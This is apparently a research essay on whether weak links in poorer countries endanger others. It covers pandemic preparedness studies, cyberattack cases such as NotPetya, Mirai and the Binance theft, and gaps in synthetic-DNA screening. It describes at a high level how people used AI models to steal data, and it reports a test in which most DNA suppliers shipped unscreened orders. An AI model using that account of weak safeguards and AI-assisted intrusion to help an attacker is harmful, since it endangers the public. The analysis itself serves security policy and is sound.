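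Three of the study's authors worked at NTI, one of the index's publishers. Two others worked at Brown University's School of Public Health, which helped construct the index, according to the acknowledgements. These ties are a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, although the authors did publish the results that were unfavourable to them.

The best independent evidence that preparedness helped comes from separating islands from other countries. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson analysed 47 islands and 142 other jurisdictions, using pre-pandemic index scores and adjusting for age, income and corruption. Outside the islands, a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were ten points higher. On the islands, the score made no meaningful difference. Many small islands have low scores and had few deaths, so grouping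 them with other countries had made preparedness look less useful than it was. However, this study also used mortality estimates from the research programme that IHME coordinates, so it doesn't settle the disagreement about how many people died in poor countries.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided that problem by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. It compared deaths in each country with that country's own pre-pandemic trend. Countries with higher GHS scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship weakened when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group. The model estimated that deaths in 2021 were about 12% above normal in advanced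 economies and 28% above normal in emerging ones.

Jang and colleagues conclude that the index mostly measures how developed a country is. That may be right. *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, another 2026 study, also found that richer countries had lower mortality after adjusting for age. But splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few countries in each, with fairly similar scores, so a moderate benefit from preparedness would be hard to detect. The sample also includes few poor countries, where better preparation might matter most.

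Outside the islands, preparedness probably saved lives but did not keep the virus from getting in. Nobody can confidently say how many lives it saved or separate its effect from that of wealth. The United States had the top preparedness score, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma and colleagues' study had lower mortality ratios than it did.

### Why trust may matter more than plans

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared infection rates and the share of infected people who died across 177 countries up to September 2021. They adjusted infection rates for climate, altitude, population density, income and other factors, and adjusted the share who died for age and common health problems. Neither the GHS Index nor any other measure of preparedness they tested was meaningfully associated with either outcome.

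Countries where people trusted their government, and especially where they trusted each other, had fewer infections. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40%. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 24% to 51%. Trust made no clear difference to an infected person's chance of dying.

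The link between trust and infections is plausible, because isolation and contact tracing depend on people's cooperation, as the Ebola response in the DRC showed. Bollyky and colleagues also found that, among richer countries, those with more trust had higher vaccination rates. But trusting societies also tend to be more equal and less corrupt, so some of the effect attributed to trust may come from those advantages.

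The studies of excess deaths partly agree. In those by Ledesma, Boyd and Jang and their colleagues, the part of the GHS Index most strongly linked to lower mortality was the "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness and public confidence in government. In Ledesma and colleagues' study, it was the only part still linked to lower mortality when they used other mortality estimates. Bollyky and colleagues found no link for this part, perhaps because they measured infections and the death rate among infected people rather than total excess deaths. A country can buy laboratories and write plans within a few years, but it can't build public trust in officials as quickly.

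### What vaccines can and can't make up for

Discovering a vaccine is a best-shot good, so strong countries can reduce the danger from weak links abroad by developing one. Even if an outbreak starts in a country that can't control it, they can protect their own people without waiting for that country to improve.

The main difficulty is protecting people until a vaccine is ready. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain began mass vaccination that December. This was very fast for a new vaccine, but countries still had to rely on other defences for eleven months. A leaky travel ban that delays the disease by 17 days covers only a small part of that time. New Zealand covered it by keeping the virus out almost entirely, and had been vaccinating people for a year when it began to reopen its border in early 2022.

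A vaccine also has to block transmission well to stop imported cases from spreading. If it prevents a fraction e of transmission, the share of people who must be vaccinated rises from 1 − 1/R to (1 − 1/R)/e. At R = 3, that share is 67% for a perfect vaccine and 83% for one that blocks 80% of transmission. For one that blocks 60%, it is 111%, so even vaccinating everyone would not be enough. This was roughly the case with COVID-19 vaccines, which prevented a great many deaths but did not stop vaccinated people from catching and spreading the later variants.

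Making and distributing enough doses is not a best-shot good, and poor countries generally got their doses last. Bollyky and colleagues left low-income and lower-middle-income countries out of their analysis of vaccination rates because so many could not obtain vaccines in 2021. A policy brief from T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks that advises the G20, says that the main international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments never secured the resources to meet its targets of vaccinating 20% of the world's population by the end of 2021 and 70% by autumn 2022. A commentary in Financial Advisor, *How to Protect the World From the Next Pandemic*, cites an estimate that a fairer rollout could have saved 1.3 million lives in the first year.

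Most of this harm fell on the countries that waited for vaccines, but the delay also created some risk for the countries that got them first. The more people a virus infects, the more chances it has to produce a variant that escapes existing immunity. Omicron, which scientists in southern Africa identified in November 2021, quickly infected huge numbers of vaccinated people in rich countries. Vaccinating southern Africa sooner might not have prevented Omicron, since the vaccines blocked infection imperfectly and variants also arose in rich countries, including alpha, which scientists first found in Britain.

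### Which diseases a strong country can keep out

A health system can only isolate people it knows are infected, so the effect of isolation depends largely on s, the share of infections passed on by people who have not yet developed symptoms or never do. If health workers isolated people as soon as they felt ill, R would fall to s × R. The figures below are round numbers chosen to resemble four real diseases.

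| Type of disease | R without control | Share spread without symptoms | R with perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Ebola | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Like SARS | 3 | 10% | 0.3 |
| Like pandemic influenza | 1.5 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Like COVID-19 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |

Strong countries can usually protect themselves from diseases like SARS and Ebola. Health workers ended the SARS epidemic in 2003 without a vaccine, although it had reached more than two dozen countries, and the Ebola cases that have reached rich countries have infected very few people there. Isolating everyone with symptoms would stop influenza too, but this is hardly realistic, because many other illnesses have similar symptoms and people pass influenza on within a few days. A country could still stop such a disease if people also reduced their contacts for a while. For COVID-19, even perfect isolation of people with symptoms is not enough,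 and a country has to find infected people before they feel ill, reduce everyone's contacts or close its border almost completely.

Diseases that already have a good vaccine are easier to keep out, even if they spread very fast. Measles is far more contagious than COVID-19, but imported cases cause only small outbreaks where nearly everyone has had the vaccine. Countries have to keep vaccination rates high, which some rich countries have failed to do.

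For disease, then, the spread claim holds mainly for new viruses that spread through the air before people feel ill. These are also the hardest to stop at the source. With better clinics and laboratories, weak countries could have contained many Ebola outbreaks earlier, but rich countries could probably have protected themselves from those anyway. The same improvements might not be enough to contain a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, which most rich countries also failed to contain. They could still give other countries earlier warning, and so more time to develop a vaccine and prepare hospitals.

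A deliberate attack could make even a strong country's border less useful, because an attacker could release a pathogen in several countries at once or inside the strong country itself. An island that closed its airports the next morning would then already have the disease inside, and would have to rely on bringing R below 1 at home.

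## Where AI-assisted cyberattacks land and whether the damage crosses borders

Cyberattacks can cross borders even when airports are closed. A hacker in one country can break into a bank in another, send payment orders to a third and have accomplices collect the money in a fourth. A weakly defended country may therefore be where the attackers work or where they first break in. Patrick's research is mostly about where dangerous groups are based, but for cyberattacks the bigger worry is that attackers anywhere could use a badly defended country as a way into everyone else's systems.

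### How AI speeds up attacks on shared software

Software companies regularly publish fixes for flaws in their products. Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw, then target people who haven't installed the fix yet. Suppose one bank installs fixes after 7 days and another after 60. The table shows how long each bank is exposed if attackers need 30 days to turn a flaw into a working attack, and if AI cuts that to 2 days.

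| | Attackers need 30 days | Attackers need 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Bank that installs fixes after 7 days | Not exposed | 5 days |
| Bank that installs fixes after 60 days | 30 days | 58 days |

On these invented numbers, the slow bank is still in much more danger, but the fast bank is no longer safe.

The International Monetary Fund, which monitors the world's financial system, warned in May that attackers with advanced AI could find and exploit flaws faster than companies could repair them (*Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks*, 2026). Because banks everywhere rely on the same software, cloud services and payment networks, many could fail at the same time.

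*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a June IMF note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), argues that this scale is the main danger, more than any new kind of attack. Its leading example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. In tests, the model found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In May the IMF was somewhat reassured that few people had access to such models, but it expected access to widen quickly. By October the best open-weight model was only six or seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

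Adrian and colleagues also cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that activity by attackers who use AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. The average time between attackers breaking into a first computer and reaching others on the same network fell by 65%, to 29 minutes. These figures don't show how much of the change was due to AI, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks.

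Poorer countries use much of the same software as rich ones but have fewer people to maintain it. Their banks also rely more on small companies for custom-made programs, which can take longer to fix. AI has so far been less effective against custom software, but that may not last, since Adrian and colleagues also say that advanced models can find flaws in old or specialised code that few human attackers understand. The IMF concludes that poorer economies "may be disproportionately exposed" to attackers who look for weak defences.

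The OECD agrees that emerging economies face growing danger, especially in Asia, where digital finance is spreading faster than the skills and regulation needed to protect it. But it calls small and medium-sized companies the weakest link, and rich countries have many of them. Recorded incidents at such companies in G7 countries rose more than fourteenfold between early 2021 and early 2025, though some of the rise may reflect better reporting. Attackers use these companies to reach the banks and large firms they supply, so a well-defended bank in a rich country may face more danger from an attack on its own payroll company than from one on a government ministry in a poor country.

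### NotPetya and code that spreads by itself

On 27 June 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that scrambled the data on a computer and copied itself to others on the same network. They wanted to cripple Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices, and got in by tampering with tax software that the government required businesses to use. Multinational companies with offices in Ukraine had the software too, and NotPetya spread from those offices to the rest of their networks.

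*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly. Together they lost about $1.8 billion, including about $670 million at the American drug company Merck, $400 million at the delivery company FedEx and $300 million at the Danish shipping company Maersk. Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days while its staff ran most of the business by hand.

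Crosignani and colleagues compared customers of the eight companies with similar firms and estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, about four times the direct losses. Customers that could easily switch to another supplier did much better than those that couldn't. The study found no significant losses among the customers' own customers, so the damage seems to have mostly stopped there instead of multiplying further down the supply chain. Many of the affected firms borrowed from their banks, which let them maintain investment and employment through the disruption.

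NotPetya is the best evidence that damage from cyberattacks spreads across borders, since an attack on Ukraine, a fairly poor country, did billions of dollars of damage in rich ones. The losses were still small for the world as a whole, at about $9 billion, or roughly 0.01% of the world economy in 2017. That figure leaves out losses in Ukraine and those of all the hospitals, government agencies and unlisted companies affected elsewhere.

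NotPetya is weaker evidence that attackers get in through poorly defended countries. The hackers chose Ukraine because Russia was hostile to it, and they might have done so even if its defences had been excellent. They also relied on a hacking tool that America's National Security Agency had developed and lost control of, and that another group published in April 2017. A month before NotPetya, attackers used the same tool in WannaCry, which spread around the world and disrupted hospitals in England without needing a way in through Ukraine.

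Microsoft had already published a fix for the flaw that the tool exploited. But if a single computer on a network lacked the fix, NotPetya could steal passwords from it and use them to get into computers that had it. One unpatched computer could therefore put almost a whole company's network at risk, so a machine in Kyiv could expose well-maintained ones in Copenhagen. The British advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully connected to each other. Companies could evidently divide their networks, but many had decided that a single network was more convenient.

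### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, kept foreign currency at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent it payment orders through SWIFT, a messaging network used by banks worldwide. About 85% of its international transactions went through New York, according to Radio Free Asia's *Bangladesh Sues Philippine Bank Over $81 Million Cyber Heist*. But the computers in Bangladesh that sent the orders had no firewall and nobody was monitoring them, according to ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*.

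On 4 February 2016, hackers used those computers to request transfers of $951 million. A typing error in one request made the New York Fed suspicious, and it halted 30 transfers worth $850 million, according to Fortune (2016). Another $20 million came back from a bank in Sri Lanka. The remaining $81 million went to the Philippines, and the thieves got away with most of it. MLex's *North Korean hackers said to have identified banks' vulnerabilities* reports that differences in the receiving banks' checks against money laundering determined whether the money came straight back or disappeared.

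In 2018 US prosecutors charged a programmer working for the North Korean government with this theft and with WannaCry, as Justice Department official John Demers later recalled. The Council on Foreign Relations' *SWIFT-related bank heists* lists other targets of the same campaign in Vietnam, Ecuador and Poland. Poland is richer than the others, but none of the four countries is a major financial centre. The hackers seem to have looked for weak members of a strong network, as the entry claim predicts.

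The case gives much weaker support to the claim that damage spreads across borders. Bangladesh, the weak link, bore the loss, and payments between other countries continued as usual. Bangladesh later argued in court that the thieves had "struck at the heart of the global financial system", but it was suing a Philippine bank in New York and had good reason to stress the American connection. If the typing error had not raised suspicions, Bangladesh might have lost nearly a billion dollars, but the harm would still have fallen mainly on Bangladesh.

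An attack that disabled a shared system would be much more dangerous to everyone else. In November 2023 criminals attacked the American arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, and temporarily disrupted trading in US government debt. Barbosa, Chen and colleagues (2024) described the case in the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report*. They judged that no cyber incident had yet threatened the financial system as a whole, but warned that trouble could spread quickly if an attack disabled an institution that is hard to replace, such as a clearing house or a large cloud company. Most such institutions are in rich countries.

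### Mirai and hijacked devices

Attackers can also take over large numbers of badly protected machines and use them against someone else. The Mirai malware took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers, many of which still had their factory passwords. Whoever controlled the devices could make them all send traffic to one target at once, until the target could no longer serve its real users.

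Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at about 600,000, according to *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017). If each device sent only one megabit per second, less than an ordinary video call needs, 600,000 of them would produce 600 gigabits per second, about the level that one of the real attacks reached. The best-known attack came on 21 October 2016, when a flood of traffic hit Dyn, an American company that helped browsers find websites, and people in America and Europe could not reach Twitter, Netflix and many other sites for several hours. The damage is hard to estimate because it was mostly lost business spread across many companies.

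About half of Mirai's targets were in the United States, while Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices. Antonakakis and colleagues conclude that unsophisticated attackers could use cheap devices to threaten "even some of the best-defended targets". Mirai did not depend on any one of the weakest countries, so the case for helping them is less strong than these findings suggest. In a separate sample, Imperva's *Breaking Down Mirai* found infected devices in 164 countries, with 12.8% in Vietnam, 10.9% in the United States, 6.2% in South Korea and a few in Somalia.

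Defence against attacks like this follows the summation model, in which each country's efforts add to the total, because securing a device does the same good wherever it is. If Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had secured all their devices, Mirai would still have had about 350,000 at its peak. The United States could have reduced the danger nearly as much as Vietnam could have by securing its own cameras. Several manufacturers could have reduced it much more by selling devices that didn't work until the owner chose a password.

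Three young Americans pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating Mirai, so the people responsible were not in weakly defended countries either. Attackers also used devices infected with Mirai against Lonestar Cell, a phone company in Liberia, which shows that the harm did not always travel from poor countries to rich ones.

### Costa Rica's national emergency

On 18 April 2022 Conti, a criminal gang based in Russia, attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry with ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. It then attacked several other government bodies. When Rodrigo Chaves became president on 8 May, he declared a national emergency. By then the treasury had been without its network for almost three weeks and was working by hand, according to MSSP Alert's *Costa Rica Ransomware Attack*. "We are at war," Chaves said, according to World Politics Review.

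The Conti gang stole 672 gigabytes of data and published almost all of it, according to INCIBE's *Costa Rica declares state of national cyberemergency* (2022), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute. The attack affected taxpayer records and the payment and customs systems. Conti reportedly wanted $10 million, and Costa Rica's government refused to negotiate.

Conti's attack on Costa Rica's government was about as bad as any cyberattack on a government had ever been, but hardly any of the damage seems to have crossed the border. Foreign companies trading with Costa Rica probably faced customs delays. Otherwise, only Costa Ricans depended on the computers that Conti locked, and no foreign company had to connect its network to the finance ministry's.

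Conti also harmed other countries, but through separate attacks. The US State Department counted more than 1,000 victims as of January 2022, before the attack on Costa Rica, and over $150 million in ransom payments, according to Dark Reading's *Costa Rica Declares State of Emergency Under Sustained Conti Cyberattacks*. In 2021 the gang shut down much of the computer system of Ireland's public health service. Stronger defences in Costa Rica would have spared Costa Ricans much disruption but would not have protected Irish hospitals, except perhaps by reducing the gang's ransom income if Costa Rica would otherwise have paid.

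### Which countries attackers hit

Attackers may find it easier to break into organisations in poor countries but have less reason to try, because there are fewer computers to attack and less money to steal. Barbosa and colleagues tested this with a database of more than 170,000 incidents at about 90,000 companies. Financial firms in advanced economies, especially the United States, suffered more incidents than those in emerging and developing economies.

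They also estimated what makes an incident more likely, using data on 16,945 firms in 42 countries from 2014 to 2022. The average firm had a 1.2% chance of a recorded incident each year. The chance was about 0.5% with internet and phone access at the level of Madagascar or Malawi, and more than 2% at Spain's level. Being well connected therefore seems to attract more attacks than it helps to prevent. But firms in countries with better-developed cyber laws had fewer incidents, which suggests weak institutions make a country more vulnerable than others with similar technology.

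These figures count only reported incidents. Many poorer countries don't require companies to report attacks, and companies may keep quiet to protect their reputations. The database draws on news stories, official records and the websites where American states list data breaches, so it probably captures American incidents unusually well.

Moderate under-reporting would not explain the difference between 0.5% and 2%. If firms in a country like Spain reported every incident, firms in a country like Malawi would have to report fewer than a quarter of theirs for the true rate to be higher in Malawi. That is quite possible in a country with no reporting law, so the data can't rule out that attackers concentrate on weak countries, but they do make it hard to argue that rich countries are mostly safe.

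Small incidents dominate counts of cyberattacks, a weakness shared by counts of terrorist attacks. The median reported loss was about $400,000. Barbosa and colleagues estimate that in a country with many incidents, the worst one in a typical year costs the affected firm $141 million, and that one year in ten includes a loss of about $2.5 billion. Those extreme cases matter most for a global catastrophe, but there are too few of them to compare countries properly.

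### What attackers have done with AI so far

Known AI-assisted attacks have hit both rich and middle-income countries. In January 2024, fraudsters used fake video of an employee's colleagues to steal about $26 million from a multinational firm in Hong Kong. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000 to keep the data private. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty companies and government agencies around the world and had broken into a few of them.

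Mexico is the clearest example of a middle-income government among the victims. In February 2026 the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that a hacker using Claude had taken about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican federal and state agencies, including taxpayer and voter records. Some of the agencies said they had found no sign of a breach. If the report is accurate, the theft was serious for the Mexicans whose records the hacker took but, much like the attack on Costa Rica, has no obvious way of harming anyone else.

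The record of AI-assisted cyberattacks is even less complete than the general statistics. Nobody can monitor an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer, and victims often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. The known cases therefore don't reliably show which countries suffer most, though they show that attackers don't target only the weakest.

In the largest theft of 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency on 29 October from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), they had started in June by compromising an employee's computer and later misused one of Binance's AI tools. The exchange and its partners froze about $2.85 billion. Binance closed for several days and said it was repaying its customers in full.

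The FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor for the Binance theft, though North Korea denies responsibility. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the FBI holds the same group responsible for stealing $1.4 billion from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, in 2025. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, attributes almost 90% of the losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korea. The average loss per North Korean attack has risen from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million.

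Binance had blocked 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 58 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁸, or about 69%. Attackers have good reason to keep trying, because a large enough prize can make a well-defended target more attractive than a poorly defended one. A 1% chance of stealing $6 billion is worth $60 million on average, while a 20% chance of stealing $50 million from a small bank is worth $10 million.

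The AI tool probably helped the hackers, but it is hard to say how much. The fake job interview that compromised one engineer's computer was a familiar trick. Elliptic, another company that traces cryptocurrency, thinks the thieves moved the money with ordinary automation under human supervision rather than with an AI agent.

The theft could also harm people who have never used Binance. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official quoted by Greig, says North Korea uses stolen money to pay for weapons of mass destruction. Such a theft can endanger other countries wherever it happens, and rich, well-protected companies usually hold the largest sums.

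### Whether the weak point is a country or a product

These attacks exploited different kinds of weakness, and different people could have corrected them.

| Attack | Main weakness | Who could have corrected it | Where most of the known loss fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Compulsory tax software and undivided company networks | The software's maker and the multinationals | Ukraine, multinationals and their customers |
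| Bangladesh Bank | Unprotected payment computers | Bangladesh Bank | Bangladesh |
| Mirai | Insecure cameras, recorders and routers | Manufacturers and owners worldwide | Websites and their users, many of them American |
| Costa Rica | Government computers | The Costa Rican government | Costa Rica |
| Binance | Engineers' computers and access to funds | Binance | Binance |

In Bangladesh and Costa Rica, where a national institution was the weak point, most of the harm stayed in that country. NotPetya and Mirai crossed borders because people in many countries used the same products or networks. Five well-known cases can't prove a general rule, but there is good reason to expect one, because malicious code needs a working connection to its next victim, and a ministry's records provide fewer connections than a program that thousands of companies have installed.

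A weakly defended country could endanger others if it controls something they depend on. Its government might require foreign companies to install a badly protected program, as Ukraine's did. Its banks might have access to a payment network that accepts their orders without much checking. It might be home to a supplier with customers around the world, which is the OECD's worry about parts of Asia. A rich country concerned with its own safety would look for these connections first, and they are not necessarily in the countries with the lowest cybersecurity scores.

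AI will probably make shared products more important. When a model finds a flaw in a widely used operating system, that flaw exists in every country, including the best defended. Writing the fix is a best-shot good, because one competent company can do it for the whole world. But somebody has to install the fix on each computer, which may take months in places with few technicians. Until then, the people who depend on those computers face most of the danger, but attackers could also use them to attack others, as they did with the Mirai botnet.

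## Whether weak regulation in one country undoes controls elsewhere

Fixing shared software limits what attackers can do with a dangerous capability. Governments can also try to keep attackers from getting the capability or the materials needed to use it. But a government's rules usually apply only within its borders, so an attacker who can't buy something in Germany may be able to order it from a country that doesn't restrict it.

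*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, January 2026) argues in general terms that weak rules in one country endanger others. Companies around the world build products on the same few AI models. Governments with weak rules or few technical experts may miss faults and misuse, which can then spread through shared data, software and supply chains. Harmful material from a badly supervised system could even end up in the training data for later models built elsewhere.

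The paper is conceptual and gives no example of harm spreading from a weakly regulated country to a strongly regulated one. In most of its examples, harm spreads in the opposite direction. ChatGPT, an American product, falsely linked an Australian mayor to a bribery scandal. In a hypothetical case, a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an American model, and the chatbot gives patients wrong information.

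Weak regulation in one country can undo controls elsewhere only if someone there can supply what an attacker needs and foreigners can obtain it without passing another check. How likely that is depends on what the rules cover.

### Training frontier models

Few poor countries have policies on dangerous AI. NTI's *Exploring AI-Biosecurity Governance in the Global South* examined 141 countries in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Only 27% (about 38) had a national AI strategy, which is not a law, and none of the strategies addressed biosecurity. The research predates the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, so more countries may have strategies by now.

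These gaps matter little for frontier models, because nearly all of them come from companies in the United States and China. A developer escaping its home country's rules would need huge numbers of advanced chips, a power station's worth of electricity and many skilled engineers. It would be more likely to find them in a rich country with light rules, such as the United Arab Emirates, than in Somalia.

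Differences between the countries that produce models matter much more. Suppose American regulators made companies withhold a model with dangerous biological skills, and a Chinese company published an equally capable one six months later. The American rule would have delayed the spread of those skills by six months, however strict or lax the other 190 or so countries were. NTI says the countries where most models are made have taken only initial steps to address biological risks.

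Specialised biological models are an exception, since some are small enough for a university laboratory to train. NTI warns that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and that most AI strategies don't cover small models. According to figures on NTI's website, fewer than 3% of biological AI models have safeguards against misuse. Many more countries could produce such models, so weak regulation in one country could do more damage here.

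### Hosting models and selling access

The developer of a closed model controls who uses it, so the developer's home government can regulate access. No one in a country with weaker regulation can sell access to the model, because no one there has a copy.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable computers can offer access to the model. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, but customers can rent computing power from abroad. One permissive country is therefore enough to defeat rules on hosting. Many attackers wouldn't need one, because smaller models run on a single good computer. The most important decision is whether to publish the weights, and developers make it in the countries that produce the models.

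Rules on hosting could still make misuse less convenient and give the police records to examine. But permissive hosts are not always in countries with weak regulation. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a hosting company in California whose servers controlled large networks of hijacked computers. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost overnight, but recovered within months as the spammers found other hosts.

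### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order DNA from companies that make it to the customer's design. Companies that screen their orders check whether the requested sequence resembles part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. As of 2024, no country legally required such screening, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

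Several governments have since started to act. The table combines a survey of national policies by Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, with details of the newest American policy from NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| Place | What the rules say | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anyone with federal funding for life sciences must buy from certified suppliers that screen | Issued on 5 November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 |
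| European Union | All suppliers must screen, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Suppliers must screen | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetic modification |
| United Kingdom | Suppliers and customers should follow official guidance | Voluntary since October 2024 |
| China and India | No national policy | Some large Chinese suppliers screen voluntarily |

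None of these governments yet requires every supplier to screen. The American policy improves on the framework it replaced, because a government agency will test the screening systems and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money.

Worldwide coverage looks even worse. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening systems that outsiders can identify. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries said their suppliers did little or no screening. Zakaria and colleagues argue that customers can seek out the places with the weakest checks, so protection depends on the least strict rules available. Suppliers that skip screening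 can also charge less and deliver faster, which puts those that screen at a disadvantage.

These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Some suppliers may screen without saying so publicly, and the members of an industry group whose protocol calls for screening account for most of the world market. The group includes BGI and Tsingke, two of the largest Chinese suppliers. So most orders may go to companies that screen, even though most companies apparently don't. That is only partly reassuring, because an attacker may need just a few unscreened orders.

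Screening also fails at companies that have promised to do it. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a made-up organisation with no laboratory ordered material that better checks would have stopped. Of the 38 suppliers, 36 sent it, including 12 of the 13 in the industry group. An attacker who could get past those companies would have had little reason to look for a country with weaker rules.

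In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), of the biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio, set a goal for 2030 that accepts some weak links. They want more than 80% of the 700 suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. As many as 140 suppliers could still sell without screening, so the plan also calls for enough secrecy that attackers can't easily tell which ones.

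A rough calculation shows why this secrecy is useful. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, and each of them stops 90% of dangerous ones. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would always succeed, while one who chose at random would fail with probability 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. But if nothing happened after a refusal, the attacker could try other suppliers, and the chance that at least one of three orders got through would be 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%. If the first refusal led to an arrest, the attacker's chance of success would stay at 28%.

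Reporting suspicious orders therefore matters a great deal. The American policy requires screeners to report them to federal authorities such as the FBI. In a country where suppliers have nobody to report to, or the police don't follow up, a refusal may only send the attacker to another supplier.

Zakaria and colleagues think most governments without rules have simply not considered the issue. They recommend starting with basic checks and cheap or subsidised tools, because small suppliers may give up if they face the most demanding standard first. This seems sensible, as long as nobody assumes that basic checks are good enough.

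Even universal screening would leave other dangers. Monrad and colleagues say that advances in biology and AI could make screening less reliable, in which case they would give it lower priority. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, 2026), a review by members of a Ugandan organisation, calls screening essential but no longer enough by itself. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news article about the American policy, quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, who points out that the policy applies only inside the United States and that people can make dangerous pathogens in other ways. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

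### Supervising high-containment laboratories

High-containment laboratories study the most dangerous pathogens, using sealed rooms and filtered air to keep them from escaping. In 2021 the biosecurity researchers Filippa Lentzos and Gregory Koblentz counted 59 laboratories of the highest safety level operating, under construction or planned in 23 countries. Only about a quarter of those countries scored well for biosafety and biosecurity. Just three of the 23, Australia, Canada and the United States, had national policies for overseeing dual-use research.

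According to NTI, 178 countries score less than 50 out of 100 on the GHS Index for systems to prevent deliberate biological attacks. On the 2021 count, at least 155 of them had no laboratory of the highest biosafety level, so they could not have an accident in one. But the low scores still matter, because many more countries have laboratories one level down, which also handle dangerous pathogens.

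Strict rules in one country do nothing to prevent an accident in another, and a few badly supervised laboratories could add as much risk as many well-supervised ones. But the best-known accidents happened in countries with plenty of scientific expertise. Smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in 1978 and killed a woman who worked in the same building. Anthrax from a Soviet weapons plant killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. After the SARS epidemic ended in 2003, researchers caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China.

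None of these accidents spread far, but an influenza outbreak in 1977 did. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial in China or the Soviet Union. If they are right, a single mistake led to a worldwide epidemic. Laboratories therefore support the claim that one country with poor supervision can endanger everyone better than AI training does, though the country has to be capable of running a laboratory.

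### How finance, aviation and shipping put pressure on permissive countries

Governments have decades of experience with countries whose weak rules let criminals launder money, dangerous airlines keep flying or shipowners avoid inspections.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. In 2000 and 2001 it named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative. By October 2006 it had removed all of them, mostly because they had passed new laws and started to enforce them. Countries on its current "grey list" have agreed to fix specific weaknesses under extra monitoring. The FATF can't fine anyone, but banks become more wary of customers in listed countries. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing sooner than unlisted countries.

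The economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that a country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when it was put on the grey list. Some of that fall may have other causes, because countries are often listed when they have other problems that also scare investors. Banks' fear of breaking money-laundering rules can also hurt people directly. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of companies that sent money to Somalia, where many families depended on relatives abroad.

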